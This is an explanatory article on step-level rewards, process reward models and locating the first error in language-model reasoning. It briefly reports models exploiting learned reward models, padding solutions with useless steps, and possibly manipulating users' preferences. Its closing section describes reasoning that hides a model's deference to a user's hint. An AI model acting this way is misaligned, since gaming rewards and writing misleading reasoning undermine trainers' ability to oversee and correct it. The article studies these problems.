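Rewarding Qwen3-4B for working through every subproblem on its list lowered its accuracy, but that reward did not depend on whether the work was right. Trainers can instead score each step, or find where a failed solution went wrong and have the model try again from there. Both approaches address the credit assignment problem, in which an outcome reward shows that a long solution failed but not where.

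### One reward for six steps

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, use a problem about a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. The task is to find the numerator. A correct solution could go like this:

1. Call the numerator $x$.
2. The denominator is $3x - 7$.
3. So $x/(3x-7) = 2/5$.
4. Cross-multiplying gives $5x = 2(3x-7)$.
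5. Expanding gives $5x = 6x - 14$.
6. So $x = 14$.

Suppose a model makes a mistake at step 5 of a solution, writing $5x = 6x - 7$, and then correctly derives $x = 7$ from that equation at step 6. The whole solution earns a reward of 0, so GRPO can make the four good steps before the mistake less likely too. Training can still work because the good steps also appear in successful attempts, but it takes many attempts to separate them from the bad ones.

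An outcome reward can also reinforce mistakes, as with the split that included the question of when George III's reign ended. Suppose the model writes $5x = 6x + 14$ at step 5 and then $x = 14$. The equation is wrong and its solution is −14, so the model has made two sign errors that cancel to give the right answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives a real example of a right answer with a wrong step. A model correctly doubled 6 face masks a day to get 12 for two days, but explained that "there are 2 days in a day".

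One way to divide the credit is by each step's value, which is the probability of reaching a correct answer from that point:

$$V_t = P(\text{final answer right} \mid \text{problem and steps } 1 \text{ to } t).$$

A step's credit is the change it makes in the model's chance of finishing correctly, $V_t - V_{t-1}$. Suppose the model finishes correctly 90% of the time after step 4, but only 10% of the time after mistakenly writing $5x = 6x - 7$ in step 5, when it must notice the slip to recover. Step 5 gets a credit of −0.8. If the model then gives the wrong answer, 7, in step 6, that step gets −0.1. The credits for all the steps add up to the outcome reward minus the model's chance of success at the start.

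Value differs from correctness because an incorrect step can raise the value. In the solution with two sign errors, the value might fall to 0.1 at step 5 and then rise to 1 at step 6, so the second error would earn a credit of +0.9 because it makes the final answer correct again. A scorer that judges whether each step is right would mark both errors down. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes that process reward models can score steps by value or by correctness.

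### Where step labels come from

A process reward model learns from solutions with labelled steps. The labels can come from people, from sampled continuations or from another model.

Lightman and colleagues paid people to mark each step as positive, negative or neutral. For most of the data, the labellers stopped at a solution's first negative step. They saw the correct final answer but not a worked solution, since seeing one might have biased them towards one method. To qualify for the main phase, they had to agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

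The typical problem with human labels is that annotators disagree. Uesato and colleagues found reasoning errors in 4.8% of one model's solutions with right answers when two annotators had to agree on the error, but in 18.0% when one annotator was enough. When annotators stop at the first mistake, their labels also contain little information about how a solution can recover.

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced human labelers with sampling. A model continues the solution several times from a given step, and a program estimates the step's value as the share of continuations that reach the known answer. Trainers can also turn this share into a yes-or-no label. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team counted a step as correct if any of eight continuations succeeded.

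These labels can be wrong in both directions. If the model recovers from a bad step 10% of the time, the step passes with probability

$$1 - 0.9^8 \approx 0.57.$$

If the model can finish the solution from a good step only 5% of the time, all eight sampled continuations fail with probability $0.95^8$, or about 0.66, and the step is marked wrong. Sampling also takes a lot of compute, since a 16-step solution needs 128 continuations. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) reduces the sampling with a binary search, which tests the middle step and then keeps halving the part that contains the first error. This takes about four tests for 16 steps, but one wrong result can send the search to the wrong half.

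A model judge reads the solution and labels each step directly. When it is wrong, it has usually missed an error. A scorer that Zhang and colleagues trained on such labels accepted 99% of the correct solutions to school maths problems but located the error in only 44% of the faulty ones. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) reports other weaknesses in scorers that write out their reasoning. Their scores tend to cluster near the extremes, and they become more likely to reject later steps after judging one step wrong.

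Zhang and colleagues compared the three sources with two tests. In the best-of-8 test, the scorer picks one of eight finished solutions, and only the final answer is graded. In ProcessBench, the scorer looks for the first wrong step, and the test score combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on correct ones.

| Source of labels | Training samples | Best of 8 | First wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
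| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Human labels worked best for locating errors but worst for picking answers. The researchers explain that solutions often reach the right answer through flawed steps, so a scorer that overlooks the flaws can do well at best-of-8. However, the best-of-8 differences are small, and a majority vote among the eight answers scored 66.2%, higher than all three scorers.

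Sampled labels were especially poor on hard problems. On the olympiad-level set Omni-MATH, the scorer trained on them accepted only 54% of correct solutions, probably because the sampling model had often failed to reach the right answer from correct steps. Sampling and the judge agreed on the location of the error in about 40% of the data. A scorer trained on only those solutions located errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

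### The first two comparisons

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of outcome and process supervision on a language task, using GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter model. One version of the model learned from final answers in the manner of the Self-Taught Reasoner, starting with five worked examples in its prompt. Another learned to imitate human-written solutions. For each test question, both versions generated 96 solutions and chose among them by majority vote or with the help of a trained scorer.

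| Trained on | Chooses by | Wrong answers | Wrong reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step scorer | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training led to nearly equal accuracy on final answers, but training on final answers led to much more wrong reasoning. The figures for wrong reasoning are rough because they come from 200 problems per model and annotators often disagreed.

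Most of the difference came from imitating human solutions. For the model trained that way, replacing the outcome scorer with a step scorer changed little, apparently because the outcome scorer had also learned to check steps. Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer. When they used an outcome scorer as the reward for the model that had started from five examples, wrong reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this result may not carry over to other subjects, because in maths bad steps rarely lead to right answers.

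Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, used harder problems and far more labels. They trained only the scorers that chose among solutions, not the model that wrote them. Their step scorer estimated the probability that each step was right and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. With models built on GPT-4, it solved 78.2% of 500 problems from the MATH test by choosing from as many as 1,860 solutions to each. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, it reached 72.9% by choosing from 100 solutions to each, compared with 63.8% for an outcome scorer and 61.3% for a majority vote.

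The two scorers had trained on different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. The large step scorer took the place of human labellers. One small scorer learned from its labels for each step, another from its verdicts on whole solutions, and a third from checks of the final answer. Step labels worked best at every amount of data tested. Verdicts on whole solutions worked better than answer checks because the large scorer could reject a right answer with wrong reasoning. Step labels share this advantage and also help by showing where the error is.

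Lightman and colleagues attribute the near tie in the DeepMind study to its small amount of step supervision, which covered 1,560 solutions. In their own experiments, a little step supervision did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision. But they tested only how well scorers choose among finished solutions, not whether step scores would also be better rewards for training the model that writes the solutions.

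### Why DeepSeek gave up on step scorers

The *DeepSeek-R1* report lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Finally, a model trained against a learned reward model inevitably finds ways to exploit it, and retraining the reward model takes more computation and complicates training.

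If the reward adds up the scores of individual steps, a model can increase its reward by writing extra steps that are true but useless. OpenAI's labellers saw a similar problem in an early phase of their work, when solutions grew one approved step at a time. Some solutions kept adding reasonable remarks that made little progress.

DeepSeek found that step scorers were good at ranking finished answers and helpful for guiding a search. It judged their advantages in large-scale reinforcement learning too limited to justify the extra computation, but gave no figures for these attempts. It also said that the failures don't show the method cannot work.

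Researchers have proposed answers to each objection. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) scores whole thoughts, so trainers don't have to define very small steps. Discarding automatic labels on which two methods disagree makes the rest more reliable. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a way to keep updating the scorer during training without step labels, which makes the scorer harder to exploit. Of two methods from 2026, one removes the scorer and the other uses it only when every attempt at a problem fails.

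### Restarting at the model's own guess

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, use the model itself to find the first wrong step. Their method, Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO), has four stages:

1. The model attempts a problem, marking the end of each step, until one attempt fails.
2. A prompt tells the model that its answer was wrong and asks for the number of the first wrong step.
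3. A program keeps the steps before that one, and the model writes four new endings.
4. The program checks the four answers and compares them using GRPO's formula, and training changes the probability of only the new text.

The model also trains on four ordinary attempts at the same problem. If it makes the expansion error in the fraction problem and correctly names step 5, it keeps steps 1 to 4 and retries the expansion in four new endings. These all start from the same equation, so the differences in their results must come from what the model wrote next. If it names step 6 by mistake, it keeps the wrong equation and has to correct it in every ending. If it names step 3, it only repeats some correct steps.

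Samanta and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, training needs fewer samples if it restarts from points in the model's reasoning where a different next step would improve the model's chances of success by at least a set amount. If a randomly chosen point has probability $p$ of being one of these, a perfect detector cuts the number of samples needed for an update by a factor of $1/p^2$ compared with random restarts. When $p$ is 0.1, an update needs a hundredth as many samples.

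Real guesses are much less accurate. On programming problems that took about 17 steps, Claude Opus 4.5 judged that roughly half of the model's restarts began at or before the first error. When they did, at least one of the four endings succeeded 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% when the restart began after the error.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3-7B on 400 olympiad maths problems and tested them on ten sets of questions. SRPO scored best on seven sets with Qwen and six with OLMo. The table shows scores on the olympiad problems for Qwen and on three other subjects for both models.

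| Model and test | Before training | GRPO | Random restarts | SRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, olympiad maths | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.7 | 25.5 |
| Qwen, everyday knowledge | 65.8 | 66.1 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Qwen, materials science | 30.0 | 29.4 | 37.5 | 39.3 |
| Qwen, physics | 26.6 | 26.9 | 39.8 | 45.5 |
| OLMo, everyday knowledge | 72.2 | 72.3 | 56.9 | 74.8 |
| OLMo, materials science | 44.6 | 51.3 | 37.9 | 55.9 |
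| OLMo, physics | 45.4 | 42.3 | 33.9 | 54.5 |

None of the methods improved Qwen on the kind of problem it was trained on. Its largest gains were in subjects outside its training, and random restarts produced most of them. With OLMo, random restarts did much worse than GRPO on these three tests, so the choice of restart point seems to matter more for that model. Results also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points for SRPO on Qwen's physics score. Samanta and colleagues interpret the gains as better general reasoning, but a change in how the models present their answers could also have contributed.

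The programming results are clearer. OLMo reached a given pass rate two to three times faster with SRPO than with GRPO or random restarts, although each update took on average about 1.5 times as long as with GRPO. OLMo learned nothing from 87.5% of restarts at the first update and 65.6% at the last, because all four endings had the same result, usually failure.

### Steps that break and repair a solution

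Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, keep the scorer but allow for recovery from mistakes. For each step, it predicts a break probability $\alpha_t$, the chance that the step spoils valid reasoning, and a repair probability $\beta_t$, the chance that it fixes an earlier error. If $p_t$ is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step $t$, then

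$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\beta_t.$$

Suppose the probability $p_t$ that the reasoning on the fraction problem is valid is 0.95 after step 4, and the model then writes $5x = 6x - 7$. If this step has a break probability of 0.8 and a repair probability of 0.1, $p_t$ drops to about 0.20. If the model then corrects the error in a step with a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.9, $p_t$ rises to 0.91.

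This link between steps lets trainers combine two kinds of label. Human labels train the scorer on individual steps, while outcome labels, which are much cheaper, train it on the end of the solution and, through the formula, on the earlier steps. Gan and colleagues used a fifth of PRM800K, with three outcome-labelled solutions for every step-labelled one. Outcome labels can still mislead the scorer, because an error that cancels an earlier error looks like a correction. The researchers reduced this risk by using outcome data that another model had filtered.

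They then trained Qwen3-4B on 8,000 maths problems. The reward usually came from checking the model's answer. When all eight attempts at a problem failed, this check gave GRPO no training signal, so the scorer supplied the reward instead. The table shows average accuracy on six maths tests.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| GRPO without a step scorer | 63.0% |
| With a scorer trained on step labels | 59.0% |
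| With a scorer trained on outcome labels | 62.9% |
| With the Qwen team's step scorer | 63.3% |
| With the break-and-repair scorer | 65.4% |

The scorer trained only on step labels cancelled out the benefit of the training. The break-and-repair scorer gained 2.4 points over GRPO, but the whole gain came from AIME, a competition with 30 problems a year, where accuracy rose from 23.3% to 38.9%. The average over the other five tests fell slightly. Allowing for repairs seems to help, since accuracy fell to 63.2% when the researchers fixed the repair probability at zero.

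The scorer that was best at finding errors was not the best for training. The Qwen team's scorer got 70.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 65.8 for the break-and-repair scorer, but it led to lower accuracy when used as a reward. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* offers a possible explanation. Even an accurate scorer can be ineffective for training if it gives a model's attempts similar scores, because the model then learns little from comparing them.

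### When steps are worth rewarding

Steps are most useful to trainers when every attempt fails, so the outcome reward gives the model nothing to learn from, or when bad reasoning reaches a right answer and is rewarded anyway. The evidence that steps improve final answers is weaker. Lightman and colleagues showed a clear advantage from judging steps when choosing among finished solutions, but the gains in reinforcement learning are uneven. Those gains also come from models of 4 to 14 billion parameters trained on at most a few thousand problems, so they don't show whether step rewards would help at the scale where DeepSeek gave up on them.

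There is less evidence outside maths and programming. SRPO needs answers that a program can check, and labelling steps by hand takes people who understand the work. Uesato and colleagues give the example of laying out a computer chip. A program can measure its area and power use, but judging each design decision takes an expert. They recommend outcome rewards when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process rewards when it doesn't.

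They also argue that process rewards could be safer. An assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction can increase its reward by steering them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people judge each action on its merits, that later change in preferences does not increase the reward. This has not been tested on maths problems, where the only actions are reasoning steps. The argument also depends on how trainers label the steps. Labels from sampled continuations score a step by where it leads, so they could reward manipulation that raises the final score.

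## Do explicit steps make the first error easier to find?

Numbered steps make it easier for a model to point to the mistake in a solution already known to be wrong. They help much less with recognising the mistake or detecting that the solution is wrong. When correcting a solution, a scaffold can keep the good part only if the model has found where that part ends.

### The same solution, with and without numbers

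Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, showed models the same faulty solutions in two forms, as numbered steps and as ordinary text. They used eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters and 540 questions from six tests of maths, science and everyday knowledge. Their method, Thought-ICS, is a loop:

1. The model writes a solution one step at a time. The prompt asks for a single observation, calculation or deduction per paragraph. A program stops the model at each paragraph break, then calls it again with the text so far.
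2. A verifier decides whether the final answer is right, and the loop ends if it is.
3. If the answer is wrong, the model gives the number of the first wrong step.
4. The program deletes that step and everything after it. The model continues from the remaining steps, and the new solution goes back to the verifier.

The restarts resemble those in SRPO, but they happen while the model is answering and don't change its weights. In the comparison method, Token-ICS, a program joins the steps into ordinary text, and the model has to quote the exact words where the error begins.

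A problem about the distance between two parallel lines in space shows why the exact step matters. Qwen2.5-32B used a faulty method at step 3 but marked step 4 as the first error, so the program kept step 3 and the model reached another wrong answer by the same method. On the next round, it marked step 3. After the program removed that step, the model used a correct formula and got the right distance, 7.

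The reference for each solution is a consensus of three Anthropic models, Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, rather than a human label. All three models chose the same step in 68% of cases. The results therefore measure agreement with those models, which is enough to compare the two formats but not to establish how accurate either one is.

When models guessed where the first error was in a solution with numbered steps, the text before that point was free of errors in 36% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. With ordinary text, the range was 17% to 67%. Models were 2.7 times as likely to reach the right answer when they continued from an error-free beginning as when they continued from one that still contained the error. Some of that advantage may come from the problems themselves, since a model probably locates errors better in problems it nearly understands.

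Most of the gap between the formats comes from unusable replies. When models had to quote the error, 26.9% of their replies were unusable, usually because the quoted words did not appear in the solution, compared with 0.8% when they gave a step number. Averaged over the models, the text before the guessed error contained no errors in 65.5% of replies with step numbers and 47.5% without. Excluding unusable replies, both figures are about 65%. On solutions where both replies were usable, models with at least 14 billion parameters pointed past the first error 25% of the time with step numbers and 30% without. Smaller models showed no clear difference.

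Numbering therefore helps mainly by making each step easy to refer to. This is still useful to a program that has to cut a solution at the right place, or to a person reading the model's verdict.

In a well-known 2024 study, Gladys Tyen and colleagues reported that language models could not find reasoning errors but could correct them if told where they were. Samanta and colleagues consider the ability to correct unsurprising, since continuing from a correct beginning takes the same skills as solving the problem. Their own results suggest that large models can now find errors too. Better models probably explain part of the change, because even without numbered steps some of them kept an error-free beginning about two-thirds of the time.

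### Knowing that something is wrong

In those comparisons the verifier was an oracle, a program that has the correct answer and reports only whether the model's answer matches it. The table shows the percentage of the 540 questions answered correctly by each model, for five of the models, calculated from Samanta and colleagues' results for each test. The last column shows the gain in a separate run in which each model had to check its own answers.

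| Model | First answers | Oracle, error quoted | Oracle, step numbered | Gain from checking itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% | 56.5% | 63.0% | +1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.0% | 54.4% | 64.6% | 0.0 |
| Llama 70B | 62.2% | 75.7% | 77.2% | +3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 60.9% | 74.6% | 75.6% | +3.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.8% | 80.0% | 83.3% | +22.2 |

With the oracle and numbered steps, accuracy rose by 15 to 31 points across the eight models. But the oracle allowed up to ten corrections and stopped the loop as soon as an answer was right, which especially helps on multiple-choice questions. Llama 3.2 3B went from 17% to 51% on a multiple-choice science test, and eliminating wrong options may account for much of that gain. The study didn't test the model starting from scratch each time with the same help from the oracle, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from finding the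 error.

Without the oracle, most of the gain disappeared. Even with the better of two checking methods, the models flagged only 59% of their wrong answers on the first check, and Qwen2.5 7B flagged 35%. They accepted 89% of their right answers, but in a separate analysis they became worse at recognising right answers as the loop went on. Six of the eight models gained less than four points from correcting themselves, and the smallest model's score fell slightly.

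OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models were much better at checking and gained 16 and 22 points, but finding the first error may not have been the main reason. Self-Refine, an older method that criticises a solution and then rewrites all of it, came within about one and two points of those gains. GPT-OSS-120B also used about 10,000 tokens per problem for checking, compared with roughly 500 for a first answer, so it may have solved many problems from scratch while checking them.

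### Scoring the search for the first error

ProcessBench tests verifiers on about 3,400 maths solutions in which human experts marked the first wrong step or found none. It ignores later steps because it is often unclear whether they count as errors. For example, if a model writes $5x = 6x - 7$ by mistake and then correctly solves it to get $x = 7$, people can reasonably disagree about whether the last step is wrong.

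The score is called F1. Let $a_w$ be the share of faulty solutions in which the verifier names exactly the right step, and $a_c$ the share of correct solutions that it accepts. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_w\,a_c}{a_w + a_c}.$$

A verifier that approves everything has $a_c = 1$ and $a_w = 0$, so it scores zero. One with accuracies of 90% and 60% scores 72, a little below their average, because the formula gives more weight to the lower number.

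In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran recent models on ProcessBench and on their own test, which scores models the same way on 3,595 solutions in science and logic. The table shows results for three language models with thinking mode on and for the best of 13 process reward models.

| Verifier | Maths (ProcessBench) | Science and logic (LSR-Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84.4 | 64.4 |
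| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 |

Stronger models have come out since these tests, so the scores probably understate what is now possible. Every verifier scores much lower outside maths, and the drop is largest for the process reward model, whose training data covered only maths. Some of the difficulty may lie in the task itself. All three annotators agreed on 76.4% of the solutions in LSR-Ben, and Sun and colleagues discarded about 15% of the solutions they collected, some because no two annotators agreed.

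The two kinds of verifier also make different mistakes. In faulty solutions, the four best process reward models accepted the first wrong step and everything before it 52.7% of the time on average, compared with 26.6% for the four best language models with thinking off. The language models were more likely to flag an earlier, correct step as the error, as GPT-5.5 did in 41.7% of faulty solutions. For Thought-ICS, as for SRPO, flagging too early a step does less harm than accepting the first wrong step.

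### Where an error starts and where it shows

Suppose a model answers the royal question like this: "King George II issued the proclamation. He died in 1760. The proclamation dates from 1763, so he issued it three years after his death." A reader is likely to notice the problem in the last sentence, which is absurd. But that sentence follows from the ones before it, and the error is in the first sentence, which looks plausible.

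*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called PRO for such cases. PRO uses a model to check whether each step follows from what came before and whether the next step can build on it. If a step follows from the earlier text but can't support what comes next, PRO splits it into smaller steps and checks again. This finds where the error shows. To find where it started, PRO lists at most five suspect steps, has the model rewrite each one, and checks whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency. The model is then called a final time to choose the step where the error started, based on this evidence.

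Wang and colleagues prove that adding the forward-looking check can only move the first warning to an earlier step or leave it where it was, because a second test can add warnings but can't remove any. The proof doesn't show that the earlier warning is the right one.

On 400 school maths solutions from ProcessBench, PRO barely improved on GoV, a method that checks each step only against the text before it. Their F1 scores, calculated from the published accuracies, differed by about a point or less with each of four models. On medical reasoning, where researchers had deliberately inserted the errors, PRO scored 2 to 19 points higher, but with every model it also wrongly faulted more of the correct solutions than GoV did.

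The clearest support comes from a task with number triangles, in which the researchers could vary the length of the reasoning. On the smallest triangles, PRO scored 98.4% and GoV 99.4%, but on the largest, PRO scored 56.5% and GoV 46.6%. We would expect this pattern if tracing errors back to their source is useful, because an error in a long calculation can affect more steps before anything looks wrong.

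Looking ahead did not improve accuracy without a final comparison of the suspected steps. With Qwen2.5-32B, the full method located the first error in 68.1% of faulty maths solutions. Without the comparison, it did so in 44.9%, fewer than the 56.3% with all three of its special components switched off.

### When the steps are actions

Some of an agent's steps can't be undone, such as sending an email or deleting a file. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 records of agents answering questions, searching the web and handling customers' requests. People labelled each of the 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or harmful. Once an agent made a mistake, every step that depended on it also counted as harmful until the agent corrected it or moved on to something unrelated.

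Gemini 3 Flash with thinking on was the best of 20 models at judging these records. It labeled 81.6% of steps correctly, but it correctly identified the first harmful step, or correctly found none, in only 65.8% of records. Fan and colleagues suggest that later consequences make the original mistake hard to pick out.

The gap doesn't prove this, because accuracy on steps and accuracy on the first error measure different things. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and goes wrong at step 3, and a model labels every step correctly except that one. The model's accuracy on steps is 90%, but its accuracy on the first error is zero. Mislabeling any one step up to and including the first error can make the model's answer wrong for the whole record, so we should expect lower accuracy on the first error even if all steps are equally hard to judge.

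The records show that first errors occur at different points in different tasks. In question answering and web research, many agents went wrong at the first step, often with a badly formed request to a tool. In customer service, errors tended to come later, when an agent broke a company policy or misunderstood a new request, so a person checking the agent would learn little from reading only the start of the conversation.

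Models were also too lenient, often labelling neutral steps as helpful. Even so, their step labels were useful for choosing among finished attempts. On GAIA, the test of general assistants, DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking on picked a successful attempt from eight in 56.6% of cases when it judged only the outcomes, and in 64.2% when it also used its step labels.

### Supplying the answers one at a time

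Knowing how a problem divides into sub-problems can also help people diagnose a model without reading its reasoning. If supplying the correct answer to one sub-problem turns a failure into a success, the model probably had trouble with that part. *STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) automates this test. The test relies only on final answers, so it doesn't require the model's written steps to be faithful.

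An and colleagues give the example of a school maths problem about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4, and sells the rest for $2 each. The solution adds 3 and 4, subtracts the total from 16, and multiplies the remaining 9 eggs by $2 to get $18. Suppose a model gets the problem wrong. STaD first rewrites the problem to say that Janet uses 7 eggs, and the model still fails. STaD then adds that 9 eggs remain, and the model answers $18. An and colleagues conclude that the model can multiply but can't combine subtraction with multiplication in this problem.

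The minimum scaffolding level, $k$, is the smallest number of sub-answers a model must be given to solve a problem. If the model needs no help, $k = 0$. For the model just described, Janet's problem has $k = 2$. Some problems stay unsolved even when STaD supplies every step except the last.

The study covered six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, tested on school maths, harder maths and questions about dates and times. Models with similar overall scores often had different weaknesses. Qwen2.5 3B and Granite 3.3 8B both solved about 32% of the date and time questions. One common type of question involves finding meeting slots that fit several people's overlapping schedules. Even with full help, Qwen failed 23% of those questions and Granite failed 8%.

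Models also often failed in longer problems because of some skills that had looked sound in isolation. For example, they could do arithmetic on durations fairly well as a separate question, but they often needed help with it when a problem also required converting units. This resembles the compositionality gap in multi-hop questions.

A single result can mislead, however. Imagine a model that gets each of the three egg calculations right 80% of the time, with independent errors on each version of the problem. It would fail the original, fail again with one sub-answer and succeed with two in

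$$(1 - 0.8^3)(1 - 0.8^2)(0.8) \approx 0.14$$

of cases. About one problem in seven would therefore suggest trouble with subtraction, although subtraction is no harder for this model than the other steps. Counting failures over many problems, as An and colleagues do, makes such accidents less important but doesn't remove them.

STaD also needs each problem to be split into reliable sub-questions. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, writes the sub-questions and their answers, and a filter keeps a problem only if that model solves every version of it. The filter removed 41% of the harder maths problems, and the ones it kept were probably easier than average.

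### When two routes disagree

Comparing a direct answer with one built from sub-answers gives a cruder warning of error, but it doesn't require knowing the correct sub-answers. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, gave nine models 1,433 multi-hop questions to answer without documents. The models answered each question three times, first directly, then with the sub-questions listed in one prompt, and then with a separate call for each sub-question. People had already checked how the questions were split.

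Decomposition often raised the accuracy of the smaller models, by as much as 29 points, but for Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 it made little difference or lowered their accuracy. Even with these stronger models, if the direct answer and the decomposed answer disagree, at least one must be wrong, so Madhwal and colleagues have the model say "I don't know" whenever that happens.

An F1 score measured how well this rule caught wrong direct answers, combining the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that were justified. On Bamboogle, a set of two-hop questions, the rule scored 0.73 with GPT-5.1, against 0.47 for asking the model whether it was sure. On CRAG, where GPT-5.1 often gave the same wrong answer by both routes, asking scored higher, at 0.66 against 0.53. Withholding an answer when either method raised a warning scored 0.75.

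The researchers also report a "reliability multiplier", the number of correct direct answers that match the decomposed answer for each correct one that doesn't. If the multiplier is $R$, the rule withholds a correct answer with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + R}.$$

For GPT-5.1 with all the sub-questions in one prompt, $R$ ranged from 5.3 to 42 on the six tests, so the rule would withhold between 2% and 16% of the model's correct answers. A high $R$ means few false alarms, but it doesn't measure how many errors the rule catches.

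The warning also doesn't show which route failed or at which step. In 67% of the disagreements summarised for the strongest models, both answers were wrong, so switching to the decomposed answer would usually not have helped. The method used more than five times as many tokens as a direct answer.

Finding the first error also depends on whether the sub-questions match the original question. One published example is the question of which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The answer to its last sub-question is a city, so a model could answer "Germany" directly and "Berlin" through the sub-questions without making a factual error.

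### Plan errors and execution errors in proofs

A long mathematical proof can fail because one calculation is wrong or because the whole approach cannot work. Models often confuse these two failures, which need different remedies. An, Ye and colleagues (2026) observed in *QED* that models tend to abandon a sound plan as soon as one step becomes difficult, then do the same with the next plan.

QED, their system for writing proofs in ordinary mathematical language, gives the planning and the proving to separate model calls. One call, the decomposer, lists the intermediate claims and records which depend on which. Another writes the proof. Verifiers check that it addresses the exact problem, cites real theorems and covers every claim, and only then examine each step. If the proof fails, a call named the regulator chooses what to do next:

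| Diagnosis | Next action |
|---|---|
| The plan is sound but the proof contains errors | Write the proof again with the same plan |
| The plan has gaps | Change the plan, then write the proof |
| The approach is flawed | Start a new plan |

QED solved five of 18 research projects supplied by mathematicians, who knew of no existing proofs except one expert's unpublished proof of one result. QED proved that result differently. Each solved project cost about $50 to $1,000. On two of the problems, ten single attempts by GPT-5.5 Pro all left out essential steps. A simpler version of QED without separate planning didn't completely solve either problem because it kept changing strategy. These two cases suggest that a stable plan helps, but they don't show how often the regulator's diagnosis was right.

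With GPT-5.5 as the verifier, QED accepted 17 of 214 proposed proofs, and experts agreed with all 17. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if 16% of the proofs it accepts were wrong, there would be about a one in twenty chance that all 17 were right, assuming independent errors. The researchers report no similar check of the 197 rejected proofs, so the verifier may have rejected some correct ones.

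Formal proof removes this kind of doubt about the steps. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a proof is code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. If a proof derived $5x = 6x - 7$ from $5x = 2(3x - 7)$, Lean would reject it at that line. The check doesn't depend on sampling, a vote among models or how confident an explanation sounds.

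Lean may reject a true line because the author gave too little justification for it. A failed check also doesn't show whether the proof needs a better argument or a different plan. However, an author can check the composition rule before solving any subproblem by stating the intermediate claims, marking their proofs as missing, and using Lean to confirm that the main theorem would follow from them. If one of the claims later turns out to be false, the author needs a new plan even though the rule was valid.

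Lean also doesn't help if the theorem is the wrong one. In one of QED's five successes, an early solution met every condition the mathematicians had written down but turned out to be a degenerate case. This showed that the conditions were too weak, so the mathematicians had to strengthen them and run the system again. Lean would have accepted a valid proof of the weaker version, because it checks a proof only against the statement it is given.

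## When does a written decomposition mislead its checker?

Finding the first wrong step explains a mistake only if the written steps produced the answer. Sometimes a model reaches its answer another way and writes plausible steps that lead to it. In other cases the steps are the real argument, but there are so many that nobody can find the false one, even when everyone knows one exists.

### Testing whether the steps mattered

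Nobody can yet trace a large model's full computation, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly by changing something and seeing how this affects the answer. Suppose a model answers the royal question by writing that King George III issued the proclamation and that he died in 1820.

In one test, researchers cut the reasoning short by deleting one or both sentences, then ask for the answer immediately. If it is still 1820, the model did not need the deleted text. In another test, they insert a mistake by changing the name to King George II and let the model continue. An answer of 1760 shows that the model used the name. If the answer is still 1820, the model either did not use the step or detected the mistake. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) explains that the first test measures whether the model needs its reasoning, while the second measures whether wrong reasoning constrains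 what comes next.

A third test adds a biasing hint, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably 1760. Suppose the model then changes its answer to 1760 and writes that George II issued the proclamation, without mentioning the remark. A reader would conclude that the model had confused two kings, when in fact it had deferred to the user.

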